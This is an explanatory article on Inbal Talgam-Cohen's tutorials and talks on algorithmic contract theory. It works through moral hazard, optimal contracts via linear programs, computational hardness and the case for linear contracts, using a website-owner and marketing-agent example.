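# Inbal Talgam-Cohen's tutorials and talks on contract theory for computer scientists

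## What are these tutorials and talks, and how do they explain moral hazard?

Contract theory is the branch of economics about paying for work that the payer cannot observe. A website owner who hires a marketing agent sees how many visitors arrive, but not how hard the agent worked to attract them. If the agent earns the same fee whatever he does, he has no financial reason to do the harder work that the owner wants. Economists call this problem moral hazard. They define a contract as a rule that sets a payment for each observable outcome, and the theory is about choosing those payments well. Kenneth Arrow pioneered the field in the 1960s, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for their contributions to it.

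Inbal Talgam-Cohen is a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who works on algorithmic game theory, the branch of computer science that studies algorithms whose participants act in their own interest. Since 2019 she has introduced other computer scientists to contract theory in tutorials, talks and surveys, often with Paul Dütting, who is now at Google Research in Switzerland.

### The record

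The first tutorial, *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019), took place on 24 June 2019 at EC, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference on economics and computation. It lasted two hours, with Talgam-Cohen teaching Part I, on the classic theory, and Dütting teaching Part II, on modern approaches. They aimed it at listeners who probably knew about auctions, possibly knew about signalling, and had never seriously considered contracts. In her January 2026 CV, Talgam-Cohen reports 3,200 views for the tutorial and calls it the most watched tutorial of SIGecom, the ACM's special interest group in this area.

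Most of the other teaching took place in the summer of 2022. On 1 June Talgam-Cohen gave the talk *Algorithmic contract theory* (Talgam-Cohen, 2022) at TCS+, an online seminar series for theoretical computer scientists. On 20 June she and Dütting gave a second tutorial at STOC, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, in Rome. It opened the workshop *Optimizing the Effort of Others* (STOC, 2022). In July the two organised a one-day workshop on contracts at EC (2022) in Boulder, Colorado. Talgam-Cohen later gave a keynote at WINE 2023, a conference on web and internet economics, and an invited talk at FCT (2025), a symposium on the theory of computation in Wrocław. Her selected CV lists a 2019 talk on algorithms and law and a 2020 workshop on algorithms, law and policy at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, but no talk on contracts there.

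Two written works accompany the talks. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), a survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, grew out of the two tutorials. The same three wrote a much shorter text, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, for the June 2026 issue of the newsletter *SIGecom Exchanges*.

The third author, Michal Feldman of Tel Aviv University, organised the STOC workshop with Brendan Lucier of Microsoft Research and spoke remotely at the EC workshop on contracts with combinatorial structure. According to the programmes, only Dütting and Talgam-Cohen presented the two tutorials. Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Tutorials and Teaching*, also credits the 2019 tutorial to herself and Dütting.

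### Why computer scientists should care about contracts

The full title of the 2019 tutorial called contract theory "a new frontier for AGT" (algorithmic game theory). The argument for this phrase is based on a comparison with mechanism design, the design of rules, such as auctions, that lead people to report private information truthfully. Computer scientists had worked on mechanism design for about two decades. Economists had left two gaps in the field, because they mostly ignored how long it takes to compute a good auction and concentrated on optimal designs that could be too complicated to use. Computer scientists filled these gaps with a theory of computational complexity and with approximation guarantees, which bound how much a simple design can lose against the best one. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen pointed out that classic contract theory had the same two gaps, and that nobody had yet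 systematically applied the same tools to it.

They also had a practical reason. Contract theory's traditional applications are wages, insurance, venture capital, government procurement and book contracts. By 2019 much of this kind of work was moving to crowdsourcing platforms, freelance marketplaces and online affiliate marketing, where computer scientists build the systems that set the terms. Dütting and colleagues later added some evidence that moral hazard is a real problem on such platforms. They cite studies that found careless work online, others that found customer ratings too inflated to reveal much about quality, and experiments in which payment for performance improved the work.

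The slides list a decade of earlier papers, beginning with work by Moshe Babaioff, Feldman and Noam Nisan on how to pay a team whose members' efforts the principal cannot see. Dütting's part of the tutorial describes that work, first published in 2006, as "way ahead of its time". The frontier claim therefore holds for contract theory as a programme of research, but less so for individual problems. Problems become computationally hard because of scale, not because they move online. For instance, when outcomes are combinations of many events, their number grows exponentially. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen conceded in Part II that a setting with a single agent, and with every action and outcome written out in full, holds little computational interest.

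In her TCS+ talk, Talgam-Cohen explained the difference between mechanism design and contracts in terms of an algorithm's input and output. Mechanism design gives participants a reason to report the input truthfully, while a contract gives someone a reason to carry out the task the algorithm has assigned them.

### Hidden types and hidden actions

The 2019 slides use a classification from the economist Bernard Salanié to place contracts among subjects the audience already knew. In each case, only one party has private information. The cases differ in what that information is about and in who moves first.

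| Private information | Uninformed party moves first | Informed party moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden type (who the party is) | Mechanism design | Signalling, or persuasion |
| Hidden action (what the party does) | Contract design | – |

An auction is the standard case of mechanism design. Bidders know what the item is worth to them, the auctioneer does not, and the auctioneer moves first by announcing the rules. In signalling, the informed party moves first. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who may know whether the client is guilty and who arranges the evidence to persuade the judge. In contract design, the uninformed party again moves first, by setting the terms, but both parties know the same things when they sign. The agent has private information only afterwards, when he acts out of the other party's sight. The remaining cell, where the informed party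 moves first and the private information is about actions, is blank because Salanié knew of no paper on such a model and could hardly imagine an application.

The labels in the table are a convention, and some economists use "mechanism design" more broadly. Real problems can fall into more than one cell, as when an employer knows neither a worker's talent nor their effort. Smart contracts are a separate subject. They are programs that automatically carry out an agreement, often on a blockchain, after someone has decided what it should pay.

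### The model

The party who wants a task done and pays for it is the principal. The party who does it and bears its cost is the agent. By the convention of the field the principal is "she" and the agent "he". Dütting and Talgam-Cohen describe their dealings in this order:

1. The principal offers a contract.
2. The agent accepts or refuses.
3. The agent takes an action, which is costly to him and hidden from her.
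4. The action leads to an outcome, partly by chance, and the outcome rewards the principal.
5. The principal pays what the contract prescribes for that outcome.

The agent has n possible actions and there are m possible outcomes. Action i costs him c_i and leads to outcome j with probability q_ij. Outcome j is worth r_j to the principal, who then pays t_j. The expected reward of action i is the average of the rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

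R_i = Σ_j q_ij r_j

Both parties know the costs, rewards and probabilities from the start, but the principal never learns for certain which action the agent took, so a payment can depend on the outcome j but not on the action i. She may be able to guess the action from the outcome, since some outcomes are more likely under hard work, but a lazy agent can also get a good outcome by luck.

Each party is risk neutral, which means that only averages matter to them. If the agent takes action i, the expected payoffs are

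agent: Σ_j q_ij t_j − c_i

principal: R_i − Σ_j q_ij t_j

Adding the two lines cancels the payment and leaves R_i − c_i, the welfare of the action, which the two parties divide between them. A contract therefore determines how they split this welfare and, by influencing which action the agent chooses, how much there is to split.

The agent picks the action that gives him the highest payoff. Such an action is called incentive compatible under the contract. The model also gives him one action with zero cost. Since payments are never negative, he cannot lose by signing, so the model needs no separate condition to make him accept.

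Moral hazard arises when the principal pays the agent a flat fee t whatever happens. The agent's payoff from action i is t − c_i, where c_i is the action's cost to the agent, so the agent does best by choosing the lowest-cost action, however high the fee. Talgam-Cohen's slide on the subject quotes Huckleberry Finn, who sees no use in learning to do right when it is troublesome to do right and "the wages is just the same".

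Moral hazard arises only when the principal enjoys the reward while the agent bears the cost, and she cannot see which action he takes. If she could see it, she would choose the action with the highest welfare, pay the agent its cost and keep the rest. The amount she would keep, the maximum of R_i − c_i over all actions, is called the first-best. The tutorial uses it as the benchmark for how much the principal loses when the action is hidden.

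### A website owner and a marketing agent

The 2019 tutorial uses a running example in which a website owner, the principal, hires a marketing agent to attract visitors. A general visitor is worth 3 to her, a targeted visitor 7, and both together 10. The agent can put in low, medium or high effort.

| | No visitor | General visitor only | Targeted visitor only | Both visitors | Cost c_i | Expected reward R_i |
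|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r_j | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | | |
| Low effort | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Medium effort | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1 | 5.2 |
| High effort | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Payment t_j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | | |

The two visitors arrive independently, so the probability of each outcome follows from their individual chances of arriving. Part II of the tutorial uses this structure. High effort brings the general visitor for certain and the targeted one with probability 0.6. Medium effort lowers these chances to 0.8 and 0.4, and low effort to 0.2 and 0.1. For example, the chance of both visitors arriving under medium effort is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

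Now take the contract in the last row, (0, 1, 2, 5). With high effort the agent receives 1 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6, so his expected payment is 0.4 + 3 = 3.4. After the cost of 2 he is left with 1.4. The same calculation for every effort gives:

| | Expected payment | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | Welfare R_i − c_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
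| Medium effort | 2.24 | 1.24 | 2.96 | 4.2 |
| High effort | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

The agent chooses high effort because it gives him 1.4, compared with 0.44 and 1.24 for his other options. The principal keeps 7.2 − 3.4 = 3.8. If she had offered the same 3.4 as a flat fee, he would have chosen low effort, and she would have lost 2.1 on average.

The contract leads the agent to choose high effort, which is also the action with the highest welfare. The principal still gets less than the first-best of 5.2, because 1.4 of it goes to the agent on top of his costs. With a better contract for this example, she could pay him less.

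A contract can pay more for better outcomes and still fail to get the agent to take the best action. The 2024 survey and the 2026 introduction show this with a smaller example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 7 and three actions that again cost 0, 1 and 2. The cheapest action always yields 0. The middle one yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the most costly one yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. Their expected rewards are 0, 4 and 6. Under the contract (0, 1, 3), the middle action brings the agent 2 − 1 = 1 and the most costly one brings him 8/3 − 2 = 2/3. He therefore chooses the middle action, and the principal gets 4 − 2 = 2. The expected reward minus the cost of the action is then 3, while the most costly action would have made it 4. The payments rise with the reward, but not steeply enough to cover the extra cost of the better action.

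### Ties

If the website's owner lowers the payment for both visitors from 5, the agent still prefers high effort until the payment reaches about 4.43. At that point, medium and high effort each give him a payoff of about 1.06, so he has no reason to prefer either. The owner, however, gets about 4.14 if he chooses high effort and 3.14 if he chooses medium.

The tutorial adopts the standard assumption that an indifferent agent chooses the action that is best for the principal. This assumption matters little because, as SIGecom Exchanges explains in a footnote to the introduction, a small change in the contract would make the agent strictly prefer that action. For the website, a payment slightly above 4.43 is enough. The assumption saves theorists from repeatedly qualifying their results with "almost", and the extra cost to the principal can be arbitrarily small.

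### Why payments go only one way

The condition that all t_j are at least zero is called limited liability, and it means that payments go only from the principal to the agent. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen treat limited liability and the hidden action as the model's two defining features. In their typical case, an entrepreneur builds a company, and a venture capital investor has plenty of money and can spread the risk over many companies.

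Without a condition like this, the problem would have a simple solution. The principal could sell the project to the agent for a price equal to the first-best, W, and let him keep all the rewards. The contract would be t_j = r_j − W, and the agent's payoff from action i would be R_i − c_i − W. Since he would bear the cost and keep the reward, he would choose the action with the highest welfare and break even. The principal would receive W whatever the agent did.

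In the website example, W is 5.2, so the payments are (−5.2, −2.2, 1.8, 4.8). If the agent works hard, there is a 40% chance that only the general visitor turns up. He must then pay 2.2 on top of his effort cost of 2. A marketing freelancer is unlikely to sign such a contract, and one who could afford it might as well own the website.

Economists more commonly rule out the sale by assuming that the agent is risk averse. A payment t_j is then worth u(t_j) to him, where u is strictly concave, so each additional unit of money adds less value than the one before. Such an agent would turn down the gamble above, because its average is zero and it exposes him to losses. The principal would have to compensate him for the risk, so she would need to balance incentives against insurance.

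The tutorial follows a line of work from the economist Robert Innes (1990) that keeps the agent risk neutral and requires payments to be non-negative. Dütting and colleagues justify this choice by the central role that risk-neutral models have played in economics and computation. Risk neutrality also makes the problem much easier to compute with, because without the function u both payoffs are linear in the payments. The restriction on payments excludes some arrangements used in practice, such as franchise fees and performance bonds, in which the agent pays the principal. It also changes the source of the principal's loss. She pays no risk premium, but she cannot charge the agent an entry fee to recover what he earns above his costs. She can only look for non-negative payments that still make him work and leave him less than 1.4.

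## How do the tutorials find the best contract, and what do they say is wrong with it?

The contract (0, 1, 2, 5) gets the marketing agent to work hard, but it pays him 1.4 more than his effort costs. To find the best contract for the website's owner, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen teach a method that goes back to a 1983 paper by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. For each action the agent could take, the owner finds the cheapest contract that makes it his best choice. She then subtracts the contract's expected payment from the action's expected reward and picks the action that leaves her the most.

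### One linear program for each action

To find the cheapest payments for action i, the principal solves this problem:

minimise Σ_j q_ij t_j

subject to Σ_j q_ij t_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_kj t_j − c_k for every other action k

t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j

The first line is the expected payment if the agent takes action i. The second ensures that no other action k gives him a higher payoff, and the third is limited liability. The payments t_j are the only unknowns, and they are only multiplied by known numbers and added together, so the problem is a linear program. Standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes.

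For the website, let t_1 to t_4 be the payments for no visitor, only the general visitor, only the targeted visitor, and both. To induce high effort, the owner must satisfy one condition against medium effort and one against low effort:

0.28 t_4 − 0.12 t_1 − 0.08 t_2 − 0.08 t_3 ≥ 1

0.58 t_4 + 0.22 t_2 − 0.72 t_1 − 0.08 t_3 ≥ 2

Suppose she pays only when both visitors come. The condition against medium effort then requires t_4 to be at least 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57, and the condition against low effort requires at least 2/0.58 ≈ 3.45, so a payment of 3.57 satisfies both. Under high effort both visitors come with probability 0.6, so she pays 2.14 on average.

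No other contract induces high effort for a lower expected payment. Multiplying the condition against medium effort by 15/7 shows that 0.6 t_4, minus some multiples of the other payments, must be at least 2.14. Because payments are never negative, the expected payment, 0.4 t_2 + 0.6 t_4, is at least as large as this difference, so it must also be at least 2.14.

The same calculation for every effort gives:

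| Effort to induce | Cheapest payments | Expected payment | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | none | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 3.33 if both visitors come | 1.07 | 0.07 | 4.13 |
| High | 3.57 if both visitors come | 2.14 | 0.14 | 5.06 |

The optimal contract induces high effort and leaves the owner 5.06, compared with 3.8 under the original contract. If she could see what the agent does, she would get the first-best of 5.2, so she loses only 0.14 in this example.

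### Which actions the principal can induce

Multiplying a condition by 15/7 was a small use of duality, which pairs every linear program with a second one that searches for the best lower bound. Here the second program puts a weight λ_k on the condition against each other action k:

maximise Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k)

subject to Σ_k λ_k (q_ij − q_kj) ≤ q_ij for every outcome j

λ_k ≥ 0 for every other action k

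Any weights that meet these constraints give a lower bound of Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k) on the principal's expected payment. If the principal can induce the action, the largest such bound equals the lowest expected payment that does so. If the bound can grow without limit, no payments can induce the action.

This happens exactly when some mixture of the other actions leads to the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. The 2024 survey by Dütting and colleagues credits this result to Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz (1991). Suppose the marketing agent had a fourth option that cost 1.2 and whose outcome probabilities lay halfway between those of low and high effort. He could get the same probabilities by flipping a coin between low and high effort, at an average cost of 1. Under any contract, the coin flip would give him the same expected payment at a lower average cost, so at least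 one of the two efforts must be better for him than the fourth option.

The converse needs duality. If the bound can grow without limit, some weights satisfy Σ_k λ_k (q_ij − q_kj) ≤ 0 for every outcome and have a positive total Σ_k λ_k (c_i − c_k). Scaled to add up to 1, these weights describe a mixture of the other actions under which every outcome is at least as likely as under action i. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal, and the positive total means the mixture costs less.

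The action with the highest welfare always passes this test, because a contract that gives the agent the whole reward makes him choose it. But the principal would keep nothing under that contract, so an action she can induce may not be worth inducing.

### Paying for evidence

The program for each action has n − 1 conditions on the agent's choice, so by a standard fact about linear programs, some cheapest solution has at most n − 1 payments above zero. With two actions, the principal therefore needs to pay for only one outcome.

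Suppose that action 1 is shirking, which costs nothing, and action 2 is working, which costs c_2. If the principal pays only for outcome j, the agent works as long as q_2j t_j − c_2 ≥ q_1j t_j. The smallest sufficient payment, and what it costs her on average, are

t_j = c_2 / (q_2j − q_1j)

q_2j t_j = c_2 / (1 − q_1j/q_2j)

To pay as little as possible, the principal chooses the outcome with the lowest likelihood ratio q_1j/q_2j, which is the outcome's probability under shirking divided by its probability under working. The same rule appears in SIGecom Exchanges with the ratio inverted, so there the principal looks for the highest one.

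The value of the outcome, r_j, does not appear in either formula. It affects whether the principal finds work worth inducing, but not which outcome she pays for. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen explain this by saying that a reward is both value for the two parties to share and evidence of what the agent did. The optimal contract depends on the evidence, much as a statistician would use data to judge which of two hypotheses is true. The principal does not need to make such a judgment, since she can work out beforehand what the agent will do. The ratio matters because it determines how much of the payment he could collect without working.

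In the website example, a targeted visitor alone is worth 7, more than twice as much as a general visitor alone, but the optimal contract pays nothing for it. High effort always brings the general visitor, so if only a targeted visitor comes, the agent did not work hard. The smaller example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, shows that paying for weak evidence of effort can hurt the principal. Under the contract (0, 1, 3), the agent chooses the middle action and the principal gets 2. The optimal contract, (0, 0, 3), removes the payment for the middle outcome, so the agent is willing to take the most costly action and the principal gets 3.5.

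Better evidence makes incentives cheaper. If the website's owner could see only whether the targeted visitor came, she would have to pay 5 when that visitor did. Her payment would average 3, leaving her 4.2. Grossman and Hart proved in general that blurring the outcomes in this way never lowers the minimum payment. In 1979 Bengt Holmström had shown that the principal should use any further signal, such as a supervisor's report, that carries information about the agent's action that the reward does not.

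In an extreme case, one outcome occurs with a small probability ε if the agent works and never if he shirks. Its likelihood ratio is zero, so the principal can pay c_2/ε for it and keep the entire first-best surplus. If work costs 2 and ε is 0.01, the agent works for a 1% chance of receiving 200. He accepts this contract because he is risk neutral in the model, but few freelancers would accept it.

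### When a better result earns the agent less

After teaching this method, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen criticise it because the principal must know every probability exactly, the computation can take too long, and the resulting contract may seem arbitrary. They call the approach "more normative than positive", meaning it is better at prescribing contracts than at explaining the ones people write.

Their example of odd payments has four actions and six possible rewards.

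| Reward | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 2 | 2.99 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 2.2 | 2.89 |
| Optimal payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 2 | 0 | | |

The optimal contract gets the agent to choose action 3 and leaves the principal with about 2.95. It pays the agent 3.9 for a reward of 5, but only 2 for a reward of 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. An agent who could secretly throw away 0.2 of the best reward would earn 3.9 instead of nothing.

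The payments fall because the principal does not want action 4, which costs more than it adds. Only action 4 can lead to a reward of 5.2, so paying for that reward would only make action 4 more attractive to the agent. A reward of 5.1 is also more likely under action 4 than under action 3. A reward of 5 is equally likely under actions 3 and 4, so paying for it makes action 3 more attractive than actions 1 and 2 without favouring action 4 over action 3.

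A contract is monotone if it never pays less for a more valuable outcome. Economists have looked for natural conditions that guarantee the optimal contract is monotone. The best known is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which requires higher rewards to be stronger evidence for the costlier of any two actions. This is enough when there are only two actions, because the highest reward then has the lowest likelihood ratio. The six-reward example also satisfies the property, but its optimal contract is not monotone. With more than two actions, theorists need a further assumption. One is that welfare rises with cost, which fails at action 4 in the example. Another is a condition on the shape of the distributions, which "really has no clear economic interpretation", according to a remark by Bernard Salanié quoted on the slides.

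The example proves that optimal contracts can be strange, but the principal would lose little by using a less strange one. If she paid a bonus of 2.2 for any reward of 5 or more, the agent would be willing to take action 4, and she would get 2.89, about 2% less than with the optimal contract.

### Too many outcomes

The website has two types of visitor, and each may come or stay away, so there are four outcomes. With v types there are 2^v outcomes, and the linear program has to find a payment for each. Twenty types therefore require 1,048,576 payments, even though, with three levels of effort, the owner can describe the whole problem in 83 numbers: 20 values, 60 probabilities of arrival and 3 costs. A computer can still handle a million payments, but each additional type doubles the number, and 40 types require more than a trillion.

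The dual program seems easier to solve because it has only n − 1 weights to find, although it has a constraint for every outcome. The ellipsoid method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, can handle that many constraints if a fast procedure can find one that the current weights violate. Here, the procedure must find the outcome with the lowest likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under a mixture of the other actions divided by its probability under the action the principal wants.

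With two actions this is easy because the visitors arrive independently, so the procedure can consider each type separately and include it if work makes it more likely to come. With three actions, the comparison involves a mixture of two, and in a mixture the visitors are no longer independent. If an agent flips a coin between an action that attracts everyone and one that attracts no one, then whenever one visitor arrives, all the others do too.

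In *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020), Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that finding the optimal contract is NP-hard with three or more actions. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In their proof, the principal can induce an action at a certain price only if a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same product. Deciding whether such a split exists was already known to be NP-hard.

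### Letting the agent's choice be approximately best

The remedy is to relax the condition on the agent's choice. An action is δ-incentive compatible if he could gain at most δ by switching to another:

Σ_j q_ij t_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_kj t_j − c_k − δ for every other action k

The paper scales all amounts so that no expected reward exceeds 1, which gives δ a fixed meaning. On the website, a δ of 0.01 would correspond to 0.072. The 2019 slides instead multiply the expected payment for action i by 1 + δ, which implies the condition above once the amounts are scaled.

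With this relaxation, Dütting and colleagues give an algorithm whose contract earns the principal at least as much as the best exactly incentive compatible one. It runs in time polynomial in the number of visitor types and 1/δ, but only if the number of actions is fixed. The slide with the theorem omits this restriction, although the next slide notes that the running time grows exponentially with the number of actions.

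The reason is how the algorithm searches for the lowest likelihood ratio. It adds one visitor type at a time to its list of partial outcomes, then groups the partial outcomes that have nearly the same probability under every action and keeps one from each group. Every additional action multiplies the possible number of groups. Even with three actions, the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. If δ is 0.1 and no probability is below 0.1, the paper's bound on the number of groups is smaller than the number of outcomes only once there are around 50 visitor types.

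The relaxation also assumes that an agent will take the action the principal suggests even when another is slightly better for him. Dütting and colleagues argue that he may find it too complicated to look for the better one, and that workers are known to give employers more effort than they have to. A principal who does not want to rely on this can make the contract exactly incentive compatible by mixing in a small share of the reward. For a δ of 0.01, the paper shows that she keeps at least 90% of her payoff minus 0.09, and in the website example the 0.09 becomes 0.65. Some loss is unavoidable, because even for a tiny δ the relaxed contract can earn her a third more than any exact one.

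The problem is harder still if the number of actions can grow. It is then NP-hard to find an exactly incentive compatible contract that guarantees the principal any constant fraction of the best payoff. Even if the contract only has to be incentive compatible to within a tolerance δ of 1/400 or less, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 65% of that payoff. The proof builds on the extreme case above, in which one outcome reveals the agent's work. Dütting and colleagues translate a logical formula into a contract problem that has such an outcome only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so finding the outcome is as hard as solving the formula.

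For larger tolerances, a contract that pays a fixed share of the reward guarantees a constant fraction of the first-best, regardless of the number of actions, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The guaranteed fraction is small, about 6% for a δ of 0.1.

### Exact probabilities

The optimal contract for the website leaves the agent indifferent between medium and high effort, so a small error in the probabilities can change his choice. Suppose the targeted visitor comes with probability 0.41 under medium effort, instead of 0.4. With the payment still at 3.57, medium effort now gives the agent 0.17 and high effort 0.14, so he switches to medium effort and the owner's payoff drops from 5.06 to 4.10. A payment of 3.7 would have kept him at high effort and cost her only 0.08 more on average. But to choose a sensible increase, she needs to know how large her error might be.

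*The Complexity of Contracts* also considers a principal who does not know the probabilities and can only observe sample outcomes of each action. This is hard because rare outcomes can be the best evidence. The paper constructs two cases, each with two actions and two items, that differ only in which item shows that the agent worked. Until the principal has seen either rare item, she cannot tell which to pay for, and paying for both costs her more than a tenth of the best payoff. The number of samples she needs grows at least in proportion to 1/√η, where η is the probability of the rarest possible outcome.

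Sampling works if no outcome is too rare, but the guarantee requires a lot of data. On the website, the rarest outcome has probability 0.02, so the paper's formula requires about 520,000 observations of each level of effort to bring the owner within 1.8 of her best payoff with 95% confidence. Even then, the agent's choice is only approximately best for him. Fewer observations may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. To address both the sensitivity to probabilities and the odd-looking payments, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen turn to linear contracts, in which the principal pays the agent the same share of every reward.

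## What case do the tutorials make for linear contracts?

Dütting began Part II of the 2019 tutorial with the puzzle that classic theory recommends complicated payments, while the contracts people use tend to be simple and are often linear, like a sales commission. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) call linear contracts the most common form in practice. The only other common form they know of is the debt contract, which differs in paying the agent nothing for the lowest outcomes.

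In 1987 Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested that linear rules are popular because of their "great robustness". They doubted that anyone could show this in a traditional Bayesian model, where the principal can assign a probability to everything she does not know. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen quote the remark and give two arguments for linear contracts. They bound how much a linear contract can lose compared with the optimal one, and they show that it gives the best guarantee when the principal lacks certain information.

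### Finding the best share

Under a linear contract, t_j = α r_j for every outcome j, where α is the agent's share. If the agent takes action i, the expected payoffs are

agent: αR_i − c_i

principal: (1 − α)R_i

The individual probabilities q_ij matter only through the expected reward R_i. As the agent's share α rises from 0 to 1, his payoff from action i follows a straight line that starts at −c_i and has slope R_i. At any α, the agent chooses the action whose line is highest. Two lines cross at the α that makes him indifferent between the two actions, which is their difference in cost divided by their difference in expected reward.

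For the website, the lines are 1.3α for low effort, 5.2α − 1 for medium and 7.2α − 2 for high. The low and medium lines cross at α = 1/3.9 ≈ 0.256, and the medium and high lines cross at α = 1/2.

| Share α | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff at the lowest share | Principal's payoff at the lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.256 | Low effort | 0 | 1.30 |
| 0.256 to 0.5 | Medium effort | 0.33 | 3.87 |
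| 0.5 to 1 | High effort | 1.60 | 3.60 |

Raising the share within a range costs the owner money without changing what the agent does, so she only has to compare the lowest share in each range. The best of these is about 26%, which brings her 3.87, or about three quarters of the 5.06 she gets from the optimal contract. That is slightly more than the 3.8 she gets from the contract (0, 1, 2, 5), although the agent makes only a medium effort with the 26% share.

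A higher share always moves the agent towards actions with higher cost, expected reward and welfare. Some actions don't give the agent the highest expected utility at any share, so no linear contract can induce them.

The tutorial's simplest example shows why a linear contract can earn the principal less than the optimal contract. A free action always yields a reward of 1, and an action that costs the agent 4/3 always yields 3. The optimal contract pays the agent 4/3 if the reward is 3 and nothing if it is 1, which leaves the principal 5/3. To induce the same action with a linear contract, she must offer two thirds of the reward, so she pays 2 and keeps 1. She pays more because the agent gets a share of the whole reward, including the 1 that he could have produced for free.

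### How much a linear contract can lose

Dütting and colleagues proved that with n actions, the optimal contract earns the principal at most n times as much as the best linear one. Their proof follows the agent from action to action as his share of the reward rises. When he moves to a new action, he is indifferent between it and the previous one, so the principal receives all the extra welfare, which cannot exceed her total payoff at that share. In the website's example, welfare starts at 1.3 and rises by 2.9 and then by 1, while her payoffs at the three shares are 1.3, 3.87 and 3.6.

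The first-best is the sum of these steps. There are at most n steps, and none is larger than the best linear payoff, so the best linear contract always earns at least 1/n of the first-best. In the website example, this guarantees only 1.73, less than half of what the owner actually gets.

The factor n can nearly occur. In the following case, each action leads to its own reward for certain.

| | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Lowest share that induces it | Principal's payoff at that share |
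|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each reward is ten times the last, but under a linear contract the share the principal can keep is a tenth of the last, so she earns exactly 1 whichever action she induces. The optimal contract pays the agent 97.2 for the reward of 100 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her 2.8. With n actions, if each reward is 1/ε times the last and the costs follow the same pattern, the optimal contract earns her n − ε(n − 1) times as much as the best linear one. This ratio approaches n as ε shrinks.

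In this case the reward reveals the action, and a single bonus is enough to earn the principal the first-best payoff. The example therefore shows a weakness of linear contracts, not of simple contracts in general. Dütting and colleagues also constructed harder cases, in which even the best monotone contract earns only about 1/(n − 1) of the optimal payoff.

A factor of n is a poor guarantee when the agent can choose among a thousand levels of effort, but the loss can be that large only if both expected rewards and costs vary widely across actions. Suppose all expected rewards lie between 1 and H. The proof sorts the actions into groups with expected rewards from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, and shows that the loss is at most a factor of 2 for each group that contains an action. If H is 8, there are three groups, so the optimal contract earns at most six times as much as the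 best linear one, however many actions there are. In general, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to log H. It also grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest cost, provided every action costs something.

A linear contract can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions, a large spread of expected rewards and a large spread of costs. The tutorial calls such settings pathological, and Dütting and colleagues believe that few popular applications have all three properties. They do not test this belief on real contracts.

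A linear contract can also earn the principal much less than the optimal one in an ordinary-looking case. In the six-reward example, whose optimal contract is not monotone, she would have to offer the agent about 67% of the reward to get any costly work done, and would keep only 1.63. Her best linear contract pays nothing and brings her 2.01, about a third less than the optimal 2.95. A flat bonus for the higher rewards brings her only about 2% less than the optimum. The oddity of optimal contracts is a reason to look for simpler ones, but the best simple contract need not be linear.

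### When the agent may have other options

The other argument for linear contracts is that they are max-min robust, meaning that they maximize the principal's guaranteed payoff over all the cases she cannot rule out. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows some of the agent's actions but suspects he has others she knows nothing about. She judges each contract by the lowest payoff it could give her.

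Let V be the highest payoff the agent can get from the known actions under a linear contract, that is, the maximum of αR_i − c_i. Extra options cannot make him worse off, so whatever he does, his expected payment minus his cost is at least V. His expected payment alone is then also at least V. For every unit she pays him, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α, which gives

principal's payoff ≥ (1 − α)/α × V

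In Carroll's example, an agent who receives a third of the output can earn 400 from a known action. The principal keeps twice what she pays, so she is sure of at least 800.

The website's owner gets the best guarantee by giving the agent about 44% of the reward. Medium effort then gives the agent 1.28, so the owner is guaranteed 0.56/0.44 × 1.28 ≈ 1.64. She cannot count on more, because the agent might have a free action with an expected reward of 2.92, which would also give him 1.28 and leave her 1.64. The 26% share guarantees her only 0.97. The optimal contract, which pays 3.57 if both visitors come, guarantees even less. A free action that brought both visitors just over 4% of the time, and otherwise nobody, would tempt the agent and leave the owner about 0.26.

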